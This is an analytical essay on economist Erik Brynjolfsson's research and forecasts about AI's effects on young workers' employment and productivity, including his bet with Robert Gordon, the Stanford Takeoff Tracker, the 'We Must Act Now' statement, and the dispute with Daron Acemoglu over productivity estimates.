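Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tested the rival explanations by comparing employment growth across occupations, accounting for one more explanation each time. The figures below are for workers aged 22 to 25 and compare the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed.

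| What the comparison accounts for | Difference in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points |
| All three together | −8.0 points |

Accounting for interest rates barely changes the result. The jobs most sensitive to rates tend to be in fields such as construction, where AI exposure is low. However, the sensitivity measure is based on rate changes before 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work. Leaving out computer occupations also hardly changes the result, and leaving out technology firms makes it only slightly smaller, so overhiring in that industry isn't the main cause.

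Researchers still disagree about how much remote work explains the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much of it. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could on the ADP data and still found the link. They also found the decline among bank tellers, bookkeeping clerks and others who mostly can't work from home.

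Controlling for education weakens the AI explanation most, cutting the estimate roughly in half. With all three controls, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −19 points to +3, which includes zero. The education control removes part of AI's own effect if AI replaces what people learn at university, but it removes a separate cause if the pandemic disrupted students' education. The evidence is mixed. In occupations where most workers have degrees, AI exposure makes little difference to employment. In occupations where few do, employment grew in the least exposed jobs and shrank in the most exposed, and the gap appears among workers up to age 30.

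Timing is another difficulty, because exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and had begun to decline before ChatGPT. Of the roughly 30-point relative fall since the peak in mid-2020, about 13 points only reversed the boom. The other 17 are hard to explain as a return to normal, because they came after exposed jobs had returned to their pre-boom position in late 2022. But in a February 2026 update with the broadest set of controls, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. The dashboard's notes attribute the earlier falls mainly to causes other than AI.

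The ADP sample also doesn't fully represent the country. From 2022 to 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large official survey. The gaps are close in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differ mostly in education, health and public administration. Changes in the survey's population weights explain part of the difference. ADP's clients are also larger than average, and some young people may have found work at small new firms outside the sample.

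The three economists say in their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that no single study, including theirs, is definitive. The strongest reading of the evidence is that AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some office jobs, though nobody can yet separate the size of its effect from that of other changes.

### The wager with Gordon

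Brynjolfsson's bet with Robert Gordon concerns the whole economy. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, in his old co-author Andrew McAfee's newsletter, geekway, quotes the terms. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth in American private business outside farming averages over 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The stakes are $400, though Brynjolfsson told Marketplace it was more of a reputational bet.

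Gordon had pointed out that growth averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s. He expected AI to raise productivity, but much less than electricity had, and doubted that it could automate a large enough share of tasks to raise the national figure much. He said smartphones were minor compared with replacing horses with trucks.

The bet's threshold is much lower than the roughly 3% a year that Brynjolfsson forecast in 2023, and the bet doesn't mention AI. He could therefore win even if his forecast turns out to be wrong, or for reasons unrelated to AI.

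In February 2026 he argued in the *Financial Times* that the productivity gains from AI had begun to appear. Statisticians had revised job growth down while output kept rising, and he estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025. He wrote that the economy was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase", the upward part of the J-curve. Fortune (2026) reported that he also called the revival a "wake-up call" to prepare for economic transformation.

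That estimate depended on early figures for output and hours, which are subject to revision. More recent growth has been good but uneven. Productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026) and by 2.1% over the full year to that quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*).

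A rough score for the wager is possible using an August 2026 assessment that Chad Syverson, Brynjolfsson's co-author on the J-curve, wrote for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), a Washington think tank. He puts growth at about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and about 2.2% since mid-2022, with a pandemic jump and reversal in between. If that reversal left productivity on its old 1.5% path, the average from early 2020 to the third quarter of 2026 is

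(2.25 years × 1.5% + 4.25 years × 2.2%) / 6.5 years ≈ 2.0%

Brynjolfsson would then be ahead, and growth of about 1.5% a year for the rest of the decade would be just enough for him to win. Fourteen forecasters on Metaculus put his chances at 66%.

### Other causes of faster growth

The increase could have causes other than AI. If firms buy enough equipment to raise capital per hour worked by 3%, output per hour rises by about 1%, assuming capital's share of output is a third. A change in who works can also raise output per hour. Suppose ten workers each produce 50 units an hour and another ten produce 30, for an average of 40. If five of the second group lose their jobs, the average rises to 43.3, although none of the remaining workers produces more. TFP can also grow without new technology, as when a restaurant fills its empty tables and gets more from the same cooks and ovens.

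The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure of TFP that tries to remove this last effect. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* notes that this measure grew by just 0.07% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5%. The J-curve could explain the weak TFP growth, but only during the investment phase, which Brynjolfsson had just argued was ending. The bank's own economists were a little more hopeful. Their *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) found no strong evidence yet of a lasting shift, but noted that the signals were similarly mixed early in the 1990s boom.

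The timing also suggests that generative AI did not start the recent pickup in productivity. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that its effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the pickup mostly reflects earlier factors. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. The researchers still expect large and lasting gains eventually.

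Syverson is similarly cautious. Growth picked up while AI investment was still small, and just as Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses at unusual rates. He doubts that AI was the sole initial cause, though he thinks it could be contributing now. He also found that productivity had accelerated most in the sectors that use AI most, but the correlation was weak enough to be chance. Much of that weakness comes from retail, where productivity sped up a lot with little use of AI. The correlation more than doubles without retail, but Syverson says it is risky to drop an inconvenient sector when there are so few.

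Daniel Rock, who co-wrote the J-curve work, expects Brynjolfsson to win the bet but told McAfee that generative AI was still too new to show up in national figures. He credited the machine learning of the 2010s instead. That would fit a productivity pickup that began before ChatGPT, but it wouldn't explain why the older AI had its effect when it did.

Some economists do see effects of generative AI in the data. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics noted that output in the information and communication industries rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell, and concluded that AI was making a large contribution.

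AI can also raise GDP without making its users more productive, because building data centres is economic activity. Carollo and colleagues document a sharp rise in investment in these buildings and the chips inside them.

### The Takeoff Tracker

Brynjolfsson's lab launched a public set of AI Economic Indicators on 10 June 2026 (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). The set includes the Canaries dashboard and the "Takeoff Tracker", which extends Nordhaus's tests for explosive growth, as the agenda proposed. The tracker later became the "Transformation Tracker".

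The tracker follows 12 series, including growth in output and productivity, real interest rates, capital's share of income, software's share of the capital stock, and electricity generation. One of the less familiar series measures how much of a dollar spent on electronics goes to owners of capital, counting every supplier down the chain. If that share reached 100%, machines could in effect be making more machines without human labour.

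For each series, the lab uses data up to 2019 to simulate the range of values that would be normal without a transformation. A current value above 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence of transformation, and one above 95% as strong evidence. At launch, two indicators gave strong evidence, three mild and seven neutral. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* shows that interest rates had moved from neutral to mild in the update of 1 July 2026. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

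Six of the 12 indicators reached at least the mild level, compared with about 2.4 expected by chance alone. The difference is less meaningful than it looks because several of the indicators measure closely related things and the method favours trends that were already under way. The lab centres its simulations on each series' 2010 level, so a share that has risen steadily for decades can count as strong evidence without speeding up. Both of the strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are continuing old upward trends.

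Growth in output, TFP and labour productivity was neutral in the tracker, whose notes report no break from recent productivity levels. Five months earlier, Brynjolfsson had announced a productivity revival. The two claims are compatible, because growth of about 2% can be an improvement on the 2010s and still be ordinary for a period that includes the computer boom.

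## His forecasts and the disputes over them, 2024–2026

While his lab's tracker showed ordinary growth, Brynjolfsson told interviewers that AI would change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution had. Whether the two are consistent depends on which of his statements are forecasts. He often makes a prediction, raises a possibility and recommends a policy in the same interview, and headlines tend not to distinguish between them.

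### A range, then a number

In January 2024 he told the Financial Times that the coming decade could be the best in history or the worst. Nobody could score this forecast for accuracy, because it covers nearly every outcome and includes no probabilities.

In March 2025, Brynjolfsson told the economist Paul Krugman (2025), in the conversation *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*, that companies he visited were getting productivity gains of 20% to 50% from AI in particular uses, such as coding and call centres. As those uses spread, he expected them to add between a few tenths of a percentage point and a full point to national productivity growth. He put recent growth at about 1.4% a year, so the forecast implies roughly 1.7% to 2.4%, well below the 3% or so he had forecast in 2023. Krugman had asked about the bet with Gordon, so Brynjolfsson may have been thinking only of the years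 left in the decade.

He also told Krugman that existing AI could already affect perhaps half of all cognitive jobs, and that he had no doubt it was economically transformative. His own research agenda uses "transformative" more strictly. One extra point of growth would be welcome, but it would only return growth to its rate during the computer boom. "Affect" can also describe a small change, such as a tool saving an accountant twenty minutes a day.

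Brynjolfsson said AI was helping to write the code for its successors, and he didn't know whether that would lead to a very rapid takeoff. He also doubted that every business could use much more intelligence than it had, because a shop owner doesn't need Einstein to rearrange the shelves.

Brynjolfsson said that wealth and power would by default end up in fewer hands, and that avoiding this would require new ways of sharing the benefits. He also cited an estimate by Nordhaus that about 95% of the gains from innovation go to consumers. These claims can both be true, because AI could make many services nearly free for everyone while taking away the wages people need for rent.

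Brynjolfsson has a financial interest in some of these forecasts because he co-founded Workhelix, which helps large companies measure and raise the return on their AI investments. He mentioned the company to Krugman, and The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* noted the connection when he announced a productivity revival in February 2026. Workhelix benefits if managers believe that AI pays off once they reorganise, as the J-curve implies. He had been publishing evidence for that idea since 2003, so he didn't invent it to sell advice. Still, his financial interest is a reason to trust his payroll data more than his impressions from visiting companies.

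### "Bigger and 10 times faster"

By June 2026 his language was much stronger. He told Fortune's Nick Lichtenberg (2026), in *It's not going away*, that AI was augmenting minds as the Industrial Revolution had augmented muscles, so it had to be as big. "I think it's going to be bigger and 10 times faster," he said.

This prediction has no start date and no measure of the change. If the British Industrial Revolution ran from about 1760 to 1840, a tenth of that is eight years. One extra point of productivity growth for eight years would leave output per hour about 8% higher than without it, which is too small a gain to compare with the arrival of steam and factories. So either he now expected far more growth than he had told Krugman, or he was judging the size of the change by something other than productivity, but he didn't tell Lichtenberg which.

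### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026 Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Tom Cunningham, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, released a short statement called "We Must Act Now". Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reprints it in full. It makes three claims:

1. AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years.
2. This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. The risks include large-scale job displacement, and the opportunities include much higher living standards.
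3. Economists, governments and technology companies must start studying transformative AI now, and must set up incentives, guardrails and institutions that steer it towards complementing people.

More than 200 people, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed at the release, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later, nearly 2,000 had signed. The signatories ranged from Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right, and included former policymakers such as Jason Furman and Gina Raimondo. The Decoder also lists Joseph Stiglitz and Ben Bernanke. AP reported that some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed too. Korinek was on leave at Anthropic at the time.

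We can learn little from the signatures about what these people expect to happen, because "may" and "could" commit a signatory only to thinking that the chance is too large to ignore. Suppose an economist sees a 20% chance of radically more powerful AI within ten years, and a 25% chance that it would then transform the economy on this scale. She puts the chance of the transformation at 5% and can sign in good conscience, as can someone who puts it at 90%. Lichtenberg (2026) likewise writes in *We are driving in the fog* that the document is not a set of predictions.

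Critics attacked the third claim, which contains the word "must". John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing. He was glad nobody had steered the steam engine, and thought the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. A post on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, compared the statement to the politician's fallacy, the reasoning that something must be done, so any available action will do.

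Cochrane's objection is stronger against the statement's guardrails than against the research it calls for. Better statistics cost little and would be useful even if AI fell short of expectations. A rule that slows down a useful technology delays its benefits, and the organisers don't name any particular rule, so readers can't judge whether the delay would be justified. That vagueness is also how the organisers got both Krugman and Cowen to sign.

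### How Acemoglu gets 0.66%

The most surprising signature was that of Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate who expects much smaller gains from AI than Brynjolfsson does. His estimate comes from a paper first released in 2024 and published as Acemoglu (2025), *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. It relies on a version of a result called Hulten's theorem:

TFP gain = share of the economy's work that AI affects × average cost saving on that work

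If bookkeeping made up 1% of the economy and AI cut its cost by 20%, the economy could produce what it does now with 0.2% fewer resources. The total saving is the sum of the savings calculated this way for every task.

Each of the two terms is itself a product, as MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out. AI could help with tasks worth 20% of GDP, and 23% of those would be profitable to automate within ten years, so the affected share is 4.6%. On those tasks AI saves 27% of labour costs, and labour accounts for 53.5% of the value, so the total saving is 14.4%. (This is close to the 14% improvement among the support agents Brynjolfsson studied, but it isn't the same quantity.)

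4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66% over ten years

The multiplication is right and gives 0.066% a year, which the MIT page rounds to 0.07%. Acemoglu wrote 0.06% in an article for Fortune (2024). Either way, the effect is too small to detect in the national figures.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and got a gain ten times as large.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
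|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could help with, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Most of the gap comes from the share of the economy that AI affects. Aghion and Bunel assume 30%, compared with Acemoglu's 4.6%, which raises their estimate by a factor of 6.5. Their larger cost savings raise it by a further factor of only 1.6. Korinek and colleagues used a similar formula in 2026 and published three scenarios for the six years to 2030, with TFP gains of 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4%. The lowest matches Acemoglu's total for ten years.

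Brynjolfsson's forecasts are for labour productivity, which rises by more than TFP because a richer economy also buys more equipment. In the standard long-run model, labour productivity growth equals TFP growth divided by labour's share of income. With a share of 60%, Acemoglu's figure becomes about 0.1 percentage points a year and Aghion and Bunel's about 1.1. On this basis, the top of the range Brynjolfsson gave Krugman is close to Aghion and Bunel's figure, and even the bottom is about three times Acemoglu's.

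### What the formula leaves out

The formula measures how much cheaper existing work becomes. It has no term for products that don't exist yet, which Brynjolfsson expects to provide most of the value. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes Acemoglu for looking at new tasks mainly to find harmful ones. Acemoglu estimates from studies of social media that manipulative uses of AI could raise GDP by 2% while lowering welfare by 0.72%, but he leaves all new tasks, beneficial and harmful, out of his final productivity figure.

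Acemoglu's estimate also leaves out faster scientific discovery. In Fortune he admitted "a huge degree of uncertainty" and wrote that AI might revolutionise science or suddenly become able to do far more than 4.6% of tasks. He also argues that his number is too high, because early studies looked at tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and later gains will have to come from harder ones, where success depends on context and is hard to measure. This argument appears in an early abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), with 0.71% as the upper limit.

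The first input, 20%, has held up worst. It now looks low because AI can do much more than it could in early 2024. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, that anyone who still thinks AI is a "stochastic parrot" has their head in the sand. But he saw little evidence of wide adoption outside coding, and customer-service employment had barely changed. In June he had told Fortune (2026) that artificial general intelligence would matter for his projections, but that he doubted it was close. Much of his case now depends on the second input, what is worth automating in practice.

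Brynjolfsson has replied only briefly. "I don't get how he has such low productivity numbers," he told Lichtenberg in June, adding that "pretty soon" they would see who was right. He finds it somewhat contradictory that Acemoglu also thinks AI could bring significant gains if people used it correctly. But Acemoglu can consistently expect little from AI on its present course while thinking that a different course would bring large gains.

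There is a stronger reply in Brynjolfsson's earlier work. In 2017 he used much the same method to calculate that two applications of AI, in driving and call centres, would alone raise labour productivity by about 2.7% over ten years. He differs from Acemoglu in expecting a further gain from reorganisation and new inventions, but he never estimated that gain. The national figures may not settle the dispute either. Acemoglu's forecast covers only AI's contribution, so growth of 2.5% from several causes wouldn't refute him, and a few weak years would be consistent with Brynjolfsson's J-curve.

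Acemoglu signed the statement because he wants to change the direction of AI. He wrote on X that the industry's pursuit of human-level AI amounts to "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". That worry applies even if the gains are small, because if AI displaces many people and adds only 0.66% to output, there is very little new wealth to compensate them. He was also pleased that Brynjolfsson was increasingly calling for AI that complements people, which Acemoglu called his own "bugbear for almost two decades".

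### Ordinary unemployment in 2030

A month after the statement warned of large-scale job displacement, Brynjolfsson predicted little displacement by 2030. In an interview that The Washington Post published on 19 August, he forecast "enormously more capable AI", meaningfully faster productivity growth, and an unemployment rate within its historical range by that year. Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026) reproduces long extracts from the interview.

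He had also ruled out mass unemployment in 2023, although the "Now Believes" in the headline suggests a reversal. He stood by his finding on young workers and said the labour market was "closing the on-ramp" for people starting out.

Fast productivity growth doesn't by itself cause unemployment. Employment holds up only if output grows as fast as productivity, which it did during the computer boom, and American unemployment was about 4% in 2000. Brynjolfsson also expects firms to take years to reorganise, which would give people time to move to other jobs.

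The forecast is easier to meet than it sounds, though, because American unemployment has ranged from 2.5% to nearly 15% since 1948. A rate of 9% would be within that range and would still feel like a crisis. The unemployment rate also doesn't capture some of the harm he has measured himself, since a graduate who stays at university because nobody is hiring doesn't count as unemployed.

In another August interview, Faster, Please!'s *AI, jobs, and productivity*, he expected "several decades worth of humans and machines working together", and thought most of his friends in Silicon Valley had timelines "way too short" for when humans would no longer have a role. He added that he would like to extend the period of working together, so his forecast is partly a goal. In 2022 he had told Korinek that people would stay indispensable for "a few decades", and four years of rapid progress in AI had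 not shortened his estimate.

These statements are consistent if machines take over jobs long after they become able to do them. Implementation lags can explain a gap of a few years, and they support the 2030 forecast fairly well. They are a weaker explanation for a gap of several decades, especially since Brynjolfsson expects this revolution to go ten times faster than the last. For human work to last that long, there would have to be bottlenecks that machines can't remove, a steady supply of new tasks, or customers who insist on dealing with a person. Brynjolfsson has written about all of these but hasn't shown that they will last for decades, so his forecast that human work will last that long is his least supported.

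He is also less sure that the gains from AI have arrived than he sounded in his Washington Post interview, where he said they were "starting to show up" in productivity growth of over 2%. On Faster, Please! he called companies' returns from AI "somewhat disappointing", which he considered natural at this stage of the J-curve. That assessment is closer to what Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve found.

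### Other timelines

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes much faster progress. In it, AI overtakes the best human AI researchers in 2027 and reaches superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond any person's, by the end of that year.

Brynjolfsson sounds far more cautious, but he is forecasting when people will stop being economically useful. The scenario's dates, like the Metaculus median of 2032 from late 2024, are for what AI will be able to do, which could come long before that. He could accept those dates and still expect decades of human work, provided the gap between what AI can do and what it is used for stays wide. His 2030 forecast would then be much harder to defend, because firms would have had two years to adjust to machines better than their best experts.

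### Earlier and later statements

| Subject | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Productivity growth doubles, to about 3% a year (2023) | Up to one extra point of growth (March 2025); "bigger" than the Industrial Revolution (June 2026) |
| Speed | Decades, as with electricity (2017); "definitely happening faster" (2023) | "10 times faster" than the Industrial Revolution (June 2026) |
| Jobs | Disruption, "but not mass unemployment" (2023); people indispensable for "a few decades" (2022) | Ordinary unemployment in 2030, with fewer openings for beginners; "several decades" of working with machines (August 2026) |
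| Power | Workers lose bargaining power if machines replace them (2022) | Wealth and power concentrate by default (March 2025); people could lose their freedom and autonomy even amid abundance (August 2026) |
| Policy | Tax labour and capital equally, and favour augmentation (2022) | The same, plus new institutions, more research and a much larger budget for economic statistics (July and August 2026) |
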